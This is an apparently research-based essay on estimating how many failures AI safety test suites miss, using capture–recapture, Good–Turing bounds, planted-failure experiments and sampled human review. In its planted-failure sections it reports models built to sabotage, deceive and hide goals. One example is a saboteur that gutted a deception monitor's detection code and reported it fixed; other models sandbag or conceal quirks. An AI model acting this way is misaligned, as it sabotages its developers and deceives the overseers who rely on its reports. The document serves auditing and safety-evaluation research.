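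Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must estimate its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). In their example of a medical trial, comparing two-year survival among treated patients with three-year survival among control patients would not show that the treatment is better. Crucible does well on part of the validity condition, because a cryptographically signed token confirms each solution. It does badly on coherence, because users can make as many attempts as they like and need only one success to solve a challenge, and scripts make far more attempts than people.

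*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring overlap. It scores each finding's novelty by its distance from the starting prompts, public benchmarks and known families of attack. But experts testing the same model could still have reported a finding that is far from all of these, so measuring overlap requires comparing the automated and expert findings failure by failure.

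### Estimating a total from two searches

The overlap between the lists also gives an estimate of how many failures both searches missed. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from wildlife biology, and Geer (2015) recommended it to security analysts with the example of counting frogs in a pond. Suppose a biologist catches, marks and releases 60 frogs, then later catches 81 frogs, of which 51 are marked. The second catch contains 51 of the 60 marked frogs, or 85%. If marked and unmarked frogs are equally easy to catch, the 81 frogs are also about 85% of the whole population, which is therefore about 95.

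This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. With *n*₁ found by one search, *n*₂ by the other and *m* by both, the estimated total is

*N̂* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

In the invented example, the experts find 60 failures, the suite finds 81 and they share 51, so the estimated total is *N̂* = 60 × 81/51 ≈ 95. Together they found 60 + 81 − 51 = 90 distinct failures, which leaves about five that neither search found. Chapman's small-sample version, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, gives almost the same total. Its usual 95% interval is 89 to 101, but the lower end can be raised to 90 because that many failures are already known.

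Dividing the suite's 81 findings by the estimated total of 95 gives 85%, but this does not independently support the recall figure of 51 out of 60, because the two calculations are the same. Dividing *n*₂ by *n*₁*n*₂/*m* leaves *m*/*n*₁, which is recall on the human list. Both the estimated total and the recall figure depend on the assumption that the suite is as likely to find a failure the experts missed as one they found. If that assumption is wrong, both figures are wrong, and the interval of 89 to 101 does not account for that error.

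### Easy and hard failures

Suppose a model has 200 failures, 100 easy and 100 hard. The experts and the suite each find any given easy failure with probability 0.8 and any given hard one with probability 0.1. For any given failure, whether one search finds it doesn't affect whether the other does. The table shows the expected numbers.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that exist | 100 | 100 | 200 |
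| Found by experts | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by the suite | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by both | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| Found by at least one | 96 | 19 | 115 |
| Found by neither | 4 | 81 | 85 |

The suite's recall is 65/90, or 72%, on the human list, but 90/200, or 45%, on all failures. Recall on the list is too high because 80 of its 90 entries are easy failures, although only half of all failures are easy. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 90 × 90/65, or about 125 failures, which would leave ten undiscovered when the real number is 85. More testing of the same kind would not help much, since it would mainly find the easy failures again.

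Estimating the total separately for easy and hard failures would solve the problem in principle. The easy failures give 80 × 80/64 = 100 and the hard ones give 10 × 10/1 = 100, both correct. But the developer would first have to know which failures are hard, and the estimate for the hard ones depends on a very small overlap between the lists. With ten hard failures on each list, Chapman's formula gives a total of 120 if the lists share none, about 60 if they share one and 39 if they share two.

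There is good evidence that failures differ this much in how easy they are to find. In *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, 50 language models searched for 50 known software vulnerabilities, ten times each. The results varied more than they would have if every repeat had the same chance of success. The test included only vulnerabilities that models sometimes find and sometimes miss, so the results would probably vary even more in a sample that also included very easy and nearly impossible ones.

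A second automated suite may add little as another "catch", because AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading language models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. Similarly, the web security company Cloudflare says it doesn't rely on one model to scan its code because the same system tends to examine the code the same way each time.

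### When the estimate is too high

Dependence can also bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Suppose experts concentrate on conversations and the suite on agents that use tools. There are 100 failures of each kind. Each search finds failures in its own area with probability 0.8 and failures in the other area with probability 0.1. Both searches again find 90 failures, but they share only 16. Recall on the human list is 18%, compared with a true recall of 45%, and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is about 506 failures when there are actually 200. A developer creates this pattern by telling its experts not to spend time on what the suite already covers.

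Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe their earlier work on mathematics textbooks, in which they searched for citations by label and by name. Textbook authors normally cite a result in only one of these ways, so only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, and the small overlap inflated the estimated total.

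False findings also inflate the estimate. Ecologists call this the problem of ghosts, animals that appear in the data only because of an error in a genetic test. Nobody catches a ghost twice, so ghosts make a list longer without adding to the overlap. Takamatsu and colleagues measured the effect on the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026. Their first list, taken from the compiled files, was a complete record of which parts of the proof use which others. Their second list came from a text search. When the search was right 82% of the time, the estimate was 1.22 times the true total. With a better search, right 87% of the time, it was 1.14 times. They point out that this follows from algebra, because when one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true total divided by the other list's precision.

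In the invented example, ten unconfirmed findings on the suite's list would raise the estimate from 95 to 107, so experts have to confirm the suite's findings before the calculation. Matching errors also change the estimate. A strict rule that matches only 45 shared failures raises it to 108, and a loose rule that matches 55 lowers it to 88, fewer than the 90 failures counted under the original rule.

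### Failures found once or twice

Software engineers have used capture–recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document. When there are many inspectors or red-teamers, the organiser can also count how many people reported each failure. If most failures were reported by only one person each, many more probably remain to be found, whereas the search is closer to complete if nearly everyone reported the same ones.

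The statistician Anne Chao turned this idea into a lower bound in 1984. Let *f*₁ be the number of failures with exactly one finder and *f*₂ the number with exactly two. When there are many testers, the number of failures without a finder is at least about

*f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

If all failures are equally easy to find, this estimates the number of missing failures. If some are harder to find than others, the estimate is too low on average, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose 24 of the 60 failures on the human list were found by one tester, 16 by two and 20 by more. Chao's formula adds 24²/(2 × 16) = 18, so testers of this kind could find at least 78 failures. The invented suite found 30 failures that the experts missed, which is consistent with a minimum of 18 and shows that the true number can be much higher. The bound requires testers to work separately. If they share discoveries,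 few failures will have only one finder, and the list will look more complete than it is.

The related Good–Turing estimate is closer to what users care about. It gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen, and it equals *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is now the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of observations. If 12 kinds of failure appear exactly once in the suite's 10,000 runs, the chance that the next run reveals a new kind is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. This chance can be small even when many failures remain undiscovered. If each of the 81 undiscovered hard failures in the earlier example appeared in one run per million, the chance of seeing any of them in the next run would be under 0.01%.

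The observations must be runs or user encounters, as *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) emphasises. The reference list includes each failure only once, so applying the formula to it would give 60/60, implying that the next observation is certain to reveal a new failure. *f*₁/*n* is an upper bound only on average, although the paper describes it as a conservative upper bound. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29%, while the true probability that the next encounter would reveal a new bug averaged 28%. The estimate was at or above the true probability in only 53% of samples, so it cannot replace a 95% bound.

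The answer also depends on who or what produces the runs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied such estimates to fuzzers, which search for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of generated inputs. Fuzzers use earlier results to choose later inputs, which violates the assumption of random sampling. Böhme nevertheless found little bias in tests on six programs, and the estimates improved as fuzzing continued. But Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas object that a fuzzer's estimate applies only to what the fuzzer will find next, and not to how often users will meet a bug. The 0.12% above likewise applies only to failures that the suite's judge can recognise in more runs of the same suite.

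Merging similar failures also affects the Good–Turing estimate, because two failures that each appear once count as two kinds seen only once if kept separate, but as one kind seen twice if merged. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that leaving paraphrases as separate entries inflates the estimate. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, saw a related effect in motion-sensor data. When they divided 14 human activities into 44 and then 78 narrower categories, the estimated share of situations with too little data increased. A developer could therefore lower the estimate of unseen failures just by using broader categories.

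### Tests of these methods in 2026

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* builds on Good–Turing to bound the chance of meeting a new kind of failure, and its bound allows testing to stop at any time. In the test on coding sessions, a language model described each failure, and software grouped the descriptions into 538 kinds. The chance of meeting a new kind began at about 15%. Certifying that it had fallen below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, each with a correct label. A version that relied on an AI judge, with random checks against correct labels, needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions. The bound was tighter than the usual Good–Turing bounds and held throughout 97% of simulated evaluations. However, it weights every kind of failure equally, so the remaining 10% could be all trivial errors or could include a disastrous one.

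The most thorough recent test of capture–recapture concerns missing records rather than undiscovered failures. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) asks how many of an AI agent's actions appear in none of its logs. The main experiment replayed recorded agent sessions while two programs that pass on log data crashed and restarted. A separate system kept the true count. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions, of which about 7% were in no log.

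The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, with a median width of 32 actions. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical reasons. If those count as misses, the result is 269 of 300, which is too few to show that the interval meets the study's standard of 90%. The result also depended on a different kind of source from the activity logs, a record of the state in which the agent left its environment. With only the two activity logs, which failed in the same crashes, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. This worse estimate also looked more precise, because its interval was under four actions wide.

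Theodoro also tested the method in simulations by removing records from complete logs. Matching records by what the action did, instead of by an exact identifier, reduced coverage from about 95% to 89% in one environment and 40% in another. When the logs lost 12 consecutive actions at a time, coverage fell to 56%, and restoring it to 95% required intervals two and a half to three times as wide. The method also failed when the activity logs were more likely to lose the actions that the environment's final state could not show, which resembles hard failures that both searches miss. Raising the loss of those actions by a fifth cut coverage to 19%, with intervals hardly wider than before.

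Theodoro derives six conditions from these results. An auditor has to check them by studying how the system works, because the estimate doesn't show when they fail. The table pairs these conditions with their closest counterparts in a comparison between a test suite and experts.

| Condition for agent logs | Counterpart for a safety suite |
|---|---|
| No trusted counter numbers every action | No complete list of failures exists |
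| Records of the same action match exactly | Reviewers pair the same failures and no others |
| At least two logs list every action on every route, and no log loses a whole batch at once | Both searches cover all the languages, tools and session lengths in question |
| One source is of a different kind | The experts work without the suite's models and scenarios |
| Actions that the similar logs lose together are as visible to the different source as any others | Failures that AI-based searches miss are as easy for experts to find as any others |
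| The interval allows for losses in blocks | The interval allows for groups of related findings |

A safety comparison will rarely meet the fifth condition, for the reasons that make some failures hard for everyone.

Theodoro mentions two other uses of the method from 2026. Hirashima estimated how complete a security audit by language models is, treating each of several audit perspectives as a separate catch. Kansal estimated how many labelling errors AI judges had missed in a data set. Kansal's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than counting the errors found.

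Researchers can use the method without relying on independence by showing how the estimate changes as that assumption weakens. Theodoro tried this after seeing the main results, measuring dependence by the odds ratio between two sources. Intervals that assumed independence contained the true value in 250 of the 277 runs and were 24 actions wide on average. Allowing an odds ratio of up to 1.5 raised the number of runs to 271 and the average width to 40 actions.

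The odds ratio is the odds that the safety suite finds a failure the experts found, divided by the odds that it finds one they missed. A ratio of 1 means that the suite's findings are independent of the experts'. In the invented example, the experts alone found nine failures, the suite alone found 30 and both found 51, so the number both missed is the odds ratio multiplied by 5.3 (9 × 30/51).

| Odds ratio | Failures missed by both | Suite's recall |
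|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 87% |
| 1 | 5 | 85% |
| 2 | 11 | 81% |
| 5 | 26 | 70% |
| 9 | 48 | 59% |

These figures leave out sampling error. In the example of easy and hard failures, the odds ratio is about 9, so a suite that scores 85% on the human list could plausibly have a recall of 59%. Determining which row is right takes evidence from outside the two lists, such as failures that the developer planted or a random sample of the runs that the suite passed.

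## Experiments with planted failures

With two overlapping lists of failures, the developer has to guess how many failures are on neither. Planting failures removes that guess because researchers know how many they planted. They build models that misbehave in chosen ways, run the suite on them and count how many of the planted failures it finds. If they plant 20 and the suite finds 12, its recall on planted failures is 60%, with no assumption about how hard the other eight were to find. To apply that figure to natural failures, they have to argue that the suite finds natural failures about as often as planted ones.

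### Building and checking the models

The easiest way to plant a failure is with a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before each conversation and that researchers hide from the suite. Training makes the behaviour last longer. In transcript distillation, researchers train a finished model further on sample conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train it on invented reports and articles that describe the model as behaving this way. Safety researchers call the resulting models "model organisms", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

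The researchers then check that the model has the planted failure by measuring how often it misbehaves in situations that should trigger the behaviour and in similar ones that shouldn't. Without this check, a planted failure that never appears would count as a miss by the test.

These experiments also need clean models for comparison, preferably with similar extra training on harmless material, so that the suite can't succeed just by detecting retraining. One person keeps the record of which models have planted failures, and nobody who runs the suite or reads its output can see it. Recall is then the share of models with a planted failure that the suite flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. A list of human findings isn't enough to calculate this false-alarm rate.

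Controls assumed to be clean can contain the problems being tested for. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested an open-source tool of the same name that writes and runs tests for one named behaviour. For each of ten planted quirks, they compared a model with the quirk to the same model without it. The tool separated the two versions for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the transcripts showed was about as common in the ordinary model as in the planted one. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI audits of scientific results and data. The researchers read every flag on supposedly clean items and found real defects that they had introduced themselves. Without such a check, correct detections of the test builders' own mistakes would be counted as false alarms.

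### Anthropic's auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic reported planted-failure tests of three AI agents. One of them, a broad red-teaming agent developed to assess Claude 4, holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours without being given a description of them. A person had to review the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced, so the 70% is the recall of the agent and the reviewer together.

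The evaluation-building agent has an easier task. It receives a description of a behaviour and has to write a test that distinguishes models with the behaviour from models without it. It succeeded in 88% of runs. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* adds that the team ran the agent five times on each of ten models with system prompts, which implies 44 successes in 50 runs. The agent had trouble with subtle quirks, such as self-promotion, and hard-to-provoke ones, such as hard-coding the answers to programming tests. Gupta and colleagues took their ten quirks from this work, so part of the trouble may be that the baseline also promotes itself.

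The third agent, an investigator, had to uncover the hidden goal of a single model trained to keep it secret. It succeeded in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and in 42% when many agents worked in parallel and an outer loop pooled their findings. Three of four human teams had uncovered the same goal. Anthropic had used this model while developing the agent, which may have inflated the agent's success rates. More importantly, both percentages come from repeated attempts to find one hidden goal, so they don't measure what share of other hidden goals the agent would uncover.

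### AuditBench

In a larger test in February 2026, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour using either transcripts or synthetic documents, then trained the model not to confess using one of two methods. This made four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in all.

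An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Every set included ordinary chat, and most added one other technique. With text completion, the tested model continues raw text outside any chat. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the tested model's reply. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes a varied batch of up to 100 prompts for the technique.

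| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The techniques helped only when another model supplied the prompts, partly because the investigator rarely used them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried that technique. Petri scored low because its default seeds mostly set up opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours involve. Its transcripts did help the investigator identify one behaviour that takes several turns to appear, deferring to users who are wrong. The investigator identified it in 41 of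 64 runs with Petri and 17 without. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, the count fell from 60 of 64 without Petri to 37 with it, because investigators with Petri's results asked fewer questions of their own.

How the behaviour was planted mattered as much as which tool was used. Averaged over tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from transcripts and received the stronger training. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest group. Investigators using scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in about 85% of runs on document-trained models, and the tool's overall average of 58% implies about 31% on transcript-trained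 ones.

These percentages give little information about false alarms. The investigator submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. AuditBench also has no clean models, so an agent is not penalized for submitting ten guesses about every model.

### The blind test of January 2026

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would notice a Claude model that was trying to sabotage the company (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They built three saboteurs and two benign models.

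All five models came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with internal knowledge of Anthropic. One benign model was that version unchanged. The other was trained further on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. To make the saboteurs, the team gave the model a system prompt telling it to sabotage Anthropic's work and recorded its responses. They then removed the system prompt and the private reasoning from these records and trained the model on the rest. The prompt used for one saboteur asked for as much damage as possible, while the prompt used for the other two asked for subtle sabotage. The team calls all three overt because they were not trained to evade audits.

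Some of the resulting sabotage was blatant. One model, asked to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs for deception, emptied the program's detection functions and reported that the service was fixed. Outside Anthropic-related work, the sabotaging models mostly behaved like the benign ones. The two trained on the subtle prompt committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time on ordinary users' coding sessions.

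The team ran its internal version of Petri with the settings of a real audit and generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A judge model scored each transcript, and the system produced average scores and a written summary for each tested model. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

Bowman classified all five models correctly, assigning each saboteur a probability of more than 97% of being a saboteur and each benign model less than 50%. The automated output alone identified only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. The other two saboteurs' average scores were similar to those of the benign models, and nothing in their summaries identified them as saboteurs. Bowman caught them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. Scores for bizarre behaviour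 were particularly useful for finding incriminating examples.

### How averaging hid two saboteurs

The judge almost always correctly scored and described the transcripts that showed sabotage, but the system lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into one verdict.

For example, suppose the judge gives most transcripts about 2 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a saboteur produces ten transcripts that score 10. Those ten raise the average over 2,100 transcripts by 10 × 8/2,100, or about 0.04 points. The standard error of the difference between two models' averages is about 0.05, so chance could easily produce a gap that size. But a reader who starts with the highest-scoring transcripts will see the sabotage within minutes.

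The comparison models made the problem worse, because even the benign ones misbehaved more, in scattered and erratic ways, than the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues say all three saboteurs would have stood out against the production version. With the same saboteurs and judge, the automated audit therefore scores one out of three or three out of three, depending on the baseline.

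Recall also depends on which output counts as the verdict. It was 1 of 3 for the written summary and averages, and 3 of 3 for a person reading the top transcripts. A developer could instead flag a model if any transcript gets a very high score, but this rule can easily flag clean models. If the judge wrongly gives such a score to one harmless transcript in 1,000, a clean model with 2,100 independent transcripts has an 88% chance of being flagged. Having a person read the high-scoring transcripts keeps the rule's sensitivity and removes many of its false alarms. One benign model in the test had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, but Bowman looked for further clear sabotage and found none.

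Averaging is the right method for some failures. A model that quietly does slightly worse work than it could may never produce an incriminating transcript, because each flaw looks like an honest mistake. Only its average performance would reveal the problem. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated agents investigate such patterns effectively. A suite therefore needs to report both its worst transcripts and its averages, and the developer needs to fix a rule for each before opening the answer key.

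### What the small counts can support

The exact method used earlier for human-found failures gives very wide intervals for these experiments.

| Result | Count | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviours found by the 2025 red-teaming agent, with human review | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| Saboteurs surfaced by the automated audit alone | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| Saboteurs identified with a human reader | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
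| Benign models cleared with a human reader | 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |

Getting all five models right is still fairly good evidence that Bowman wasn't guessing. Coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32, and random guessing would succeed one time in ten if the auditor knew there were three saboteurs. The evidence that human reading improves recall is statistically weaker. The two methods disagreed on two saboteurs, and if they were equally good, both disagreements would favour the human a quarter of the time. The improvement is believable because the team could trace how the signal got lost.

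As with a human list, rerunning the suite on the same models doesn't narrow these intervals much, because a hundred more audits of the three saboteur models would still cover only three examples of sabotage.

In AuditBench, each tool's percentage comes from 896 runs, 64 on each of 14 behaviours, and success depended heavily on the behaviour. If the correlation between runs on the same behaviour is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.5 = 32.5 and the effective sample size is about 28. The interval for ordinary chat is then roughly 20% to 54%, compared with about 32% to 39% if the runs were treated as independent. Even if a suite found all 14 behaviours, the result would show only, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 19% of behaviours like these.

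### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

The main objection to these experiments is that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. Before they were trained not to confess, AuditBench's document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and its transcript-trained models on about 9%. The stronger training reduced both figures to 2% or less, but only because the team had noticed the problem. Similarly, Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs sometimes stated their aim in their private reasoning, and the team accepts that a model that acquired the same aim in a different way might not.

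Models with planted failures can also behave strangely in ways unrelated to those failures. In an early version of AuditBench, some models finished an answer and then invented the user's next message. The team found this in about a fifth of the 11,060 transcripts it scanned, traced it to an error in the training data, then retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports subtler damage in 80 small models released by another team. These models kept 86% of the original model's score for chat quality and 47% for natural-looking reasoning.

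It is unclear whether more realistic planting makes failures harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train small models to show harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models given the same quirk by different methods showed it about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity still did much better on some of these models than on others. They often did worst when the team had mixed the quirk into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural failure would arise. But Wang and colleagues found that one such tool, the logit lens, recovered planted behaviour better from models that had stayed closer to the original. Planting that damages the model can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. Both results mainly concern tools that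 look inside a model, and may not hold for tests that rely only on conversation with it.

Planted failures are not always easy to detect, either. Jordan and Joseph, in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, describe a contest in which one team built five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests of ability. The opposing team classified one of the five correctly at first, fewer than coin tosses would get on average, and two after it was allowed to retrain the models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that retraining restored the underperformers' full ability but sometimes also improved benign models, which made them look like underperformers.

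Researchers who use planted models have offered two main replies to the objection. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* argues that variety helps, because a method that works on many kinds of planted model is more likely to work on a natural one. This is reasonable when results agree across the different kinds, but in AuditBench they didn't. Scaffolded text completion's 58% is an average over equal numbers of document-trained and transcript-trained models. It would have been about 71% if three quarters of the models had learned from documents, and about 45% if one quarter had. Researchers know the denominator in a planted test, but they also choose which models make it up, and the average depends on that choice. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly advise testing tools on many training methods, since nobody knows which best resembles future models.

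The other reply is to add natural failures to the test. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay on the 2025 agents, notes that models with planted failures let researchers measure recall as well as precision. But it also warns of methods that work only on such models, and suggests testing auditors on problems that users found after release, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT‑4o. These cases, however, include only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

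Until there are more planted failures to test on, poor results on them are more informative than good ones. A suite that misses an open saboteur will probably miss a careful one too, but a suite that catches the open saboteur could still miss the careful one. Treutlein and colleagues therefore limit their claim to overt sabotage.

### Reporting recall as a curve

Recall depends on how subtle the planted failures are and how often they appear. An experiment that varies both and plots recall against them would be more informative than a single recall figure. It could measure subtlety by the share of expert readers who miss the failure in a transcript that contains it, and frequency by the share of the suite's runs in which the failure appears.

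Suppose a failure appears in a share *f* of runs and the judge flags it in a share *s* of those. If runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs produce at least one correct flag is

1 − (1 − *fs*)^*n*

The table applies this formula to 2,100 runs.

| Failure appears in | Blatant (judge flags 90%) | Subtle (flags 30%) | Very subtle (flags 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 47% |
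| 1 run in 1,000 | 85% | 47% | 6% |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 17% | 6% | 0.6% |

The recall measured for the same suite could thus be over 99% or under 1%, depending on what the researchers planted. If the suite's final verdicts catch far fewer planted failures than the formula predicts, the signal is probably getting lost after the judge, as it did in January 2026.

Wang and colleagues describe a convenient way to vary frequency without retraining. They average the weights of the original model and the planted one:

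*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*(original) + *q* *W*(planted)

The model has the full planted behaviour at *q* = 1 and none of it at *q* = 0. The researchers would have to measure how often the failure occurs at each setting, because the frequency may not be proportional to *q*. Lowering *q* also repairs some of the damage from training, so the models with rarer failures would be more natural in other ways. The researchers could check whether this matters by training a few models separately to the same frequency, as Szablewski and colleagues did.

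Suppose researchers plant 20 behaviours at three levels of subtlety and three frequencies. They would need 180 models, but weight averaging would reduce the number of training runs to 60. Each point on the curve is estimated from 20 behaviours, so if the suite finds half of them, the interval is 27% to 73%. Fitting one smooth curve to all the points would narrow the interval, provided the statistical model treats the nine versions of a behaviour as related. The false-alarm rate requires a separate sample of clean models. As with the miss rate, an upper bound of 10% requires at least 29 models and no false alarms.

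## Human review of flagged and passed runs

Experts can measure recall on unplanted failures by reading a sample of the suite's runs. This tests the judge rather than the search, because it can reveal failures that the suite provoked and the judge passed, but not failures that the suite never provoked. This recall is measured over runs, while the 85% recall in Part A of the invented example is measured over distinct failures, so the two aren't comparable.

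### Why reading only flagged runs hides the misses

In Part B, the suite carries out 10,000 runs and flags 200, and the experts confirm a failure in 100 of those, so precision is 50%. Recall can't be estimated from these counts because it also depends on how many failures are in the 9,800 runs that the suite passed. If nobody reads any of those, the only known failures are the ones the suite flagged, and recall appears to be 100%. If the suite actually missed 1,000 failures, recall would be 9%.

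Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely than others to have the definitive examination. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the test then seems to miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms than it really does.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Among the people who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But 75% of people with abnormal scans have a biopsy, compared with 10% of those with normal scans. Dividing the number of cases found in each group by the share biopsied gives about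 67 cases detected and 50 missed, so the scan's recall is 57%. The same correction lowers its false-alarm rate from 42% to 9%.

The mistake was common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

Flagged and passed runs need the same kind of reviewer. A developer who gives the flagged runs to experts and the passed runs to a second AI judge can create a related bias, because the second judge will probably miss some of what the first one missed, making the suite look better than it is.

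### A random sample of passed runs

The remedy is to have experts read some passed runs, chosen at random. In Part B they read 490 of the 9,800 and find a failure in two. Each run they read stands for 20, so the suite missed an estimated 40 failures:

9,800 × 2/490 = 40

The 10,000 runs therefore contain about 140 failures. The suite flagged 100 of them, so its recall is 100/140, or about 71%. Counting the two missed failures without scaling them up would have given 100/102, or 98%.

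The estimate is rough because it depends on two failures in 490 runs. The exact 95% interval for that rate corresponds to between 5 and 144 missed failures, which puts recall between 41% and 95%. The table shows how the result would change if the experts had found one more or one fewer failure.

| Failures found in 490 passed runs | Estimated missed failures | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
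| 0 | 0 | 100% | 58% to 100% |
| 1 | 20 | 83% | 47% to over 99% |
| 2 | 40 | 71% | 41% to 95% |
| 3 | 60 | 63% | 36% to 89% |

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published work. A study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected recall of 100% because none of the women who tested negative and then had the definitive examination had the disease. If one of them had, the corrected recall would have been 70%. In Cronin and Vickers's simulations of 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the definitive examination, bootstrap intervals for a corrected measure of accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time. An exact interval is safer when the experts find few misses.

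Li, Sha and Chen (2026), in *TensorBound*, used this method in a search for reports of one type of bug in the software that prepares AI models to run on chips. Language models screened 7,509 public records and excluded 6,729. Two people then independently read a random sample of 600 excluded records without seeing the models' decisions. They found four that the models should have kept, which implies about 45 wrongly excluded records in all (95% interval: 14 to 111). Human review had confirmed 264 bug reports among the records that the models kept, so the screening had an estimated recall of 264/309, or 85% (95% interval: 70% to 95%).

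Li and colleagues drew their 600 records in three samples of 200, which contained zero, three and one wrongly excluded reports. Recall estimated from each sample alone would have been 100%, 72% and 89%.

The study formally tested whether at least 95% of the exclusions were correct. The screening passed easily, with 99.3% correct in the sample, but its recall in the same results was 85%. When failures are rare, nearly all passed runs are acceptable whatever the judge does. In Part B, 99.6% of the passed runs that experts read were acceptable, although the suite missed more than a quarter of the failures. Readers can therefore learn little about recall from a safety report that gives only the share of correct passes.

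### Reading borderline passes more often

Most of the 490 reads in Part B were of harmless runs that the judge had passed. If the judge gives scores, the developer can read more of the runs that scored just below the cut-off, where misses are more likely. The developer then has to weight each result by the number of runs it represents. If a score group contains *N* runs and the developer finds *k* failures in the *n* runs it reads, the estimated number of missed failures in that group is *Nk*/*n*. The overall estimate is the sum over all groups.

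Suppose 400 of the 9,800 passed runs are borderline and 9,400 are clear passes. The experts again read 490 runs, 100 borderline and 390 clear. They find ten failures in the borderline runs and none in the clear ones. Each borderline run they read represents four, so the estimate is again 40 missed failures and a recall of 71%. Without this weighting, ten failures in 490 runs would suggest 200 missed failures and a recall of 33%.

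The 95% interval for recall is now 44% to 84%, using a method for weighted counts based on the gamma distribution. Most of the improvement is at the upper end, because ten observed misses make it implausible that the suite missed only a few. The lower end barely moves because it depends on the clear passes, and the experts have read only about 4% of those. If they had read 1,500 clear passes and found no misses, the lower end would rise to 56%.

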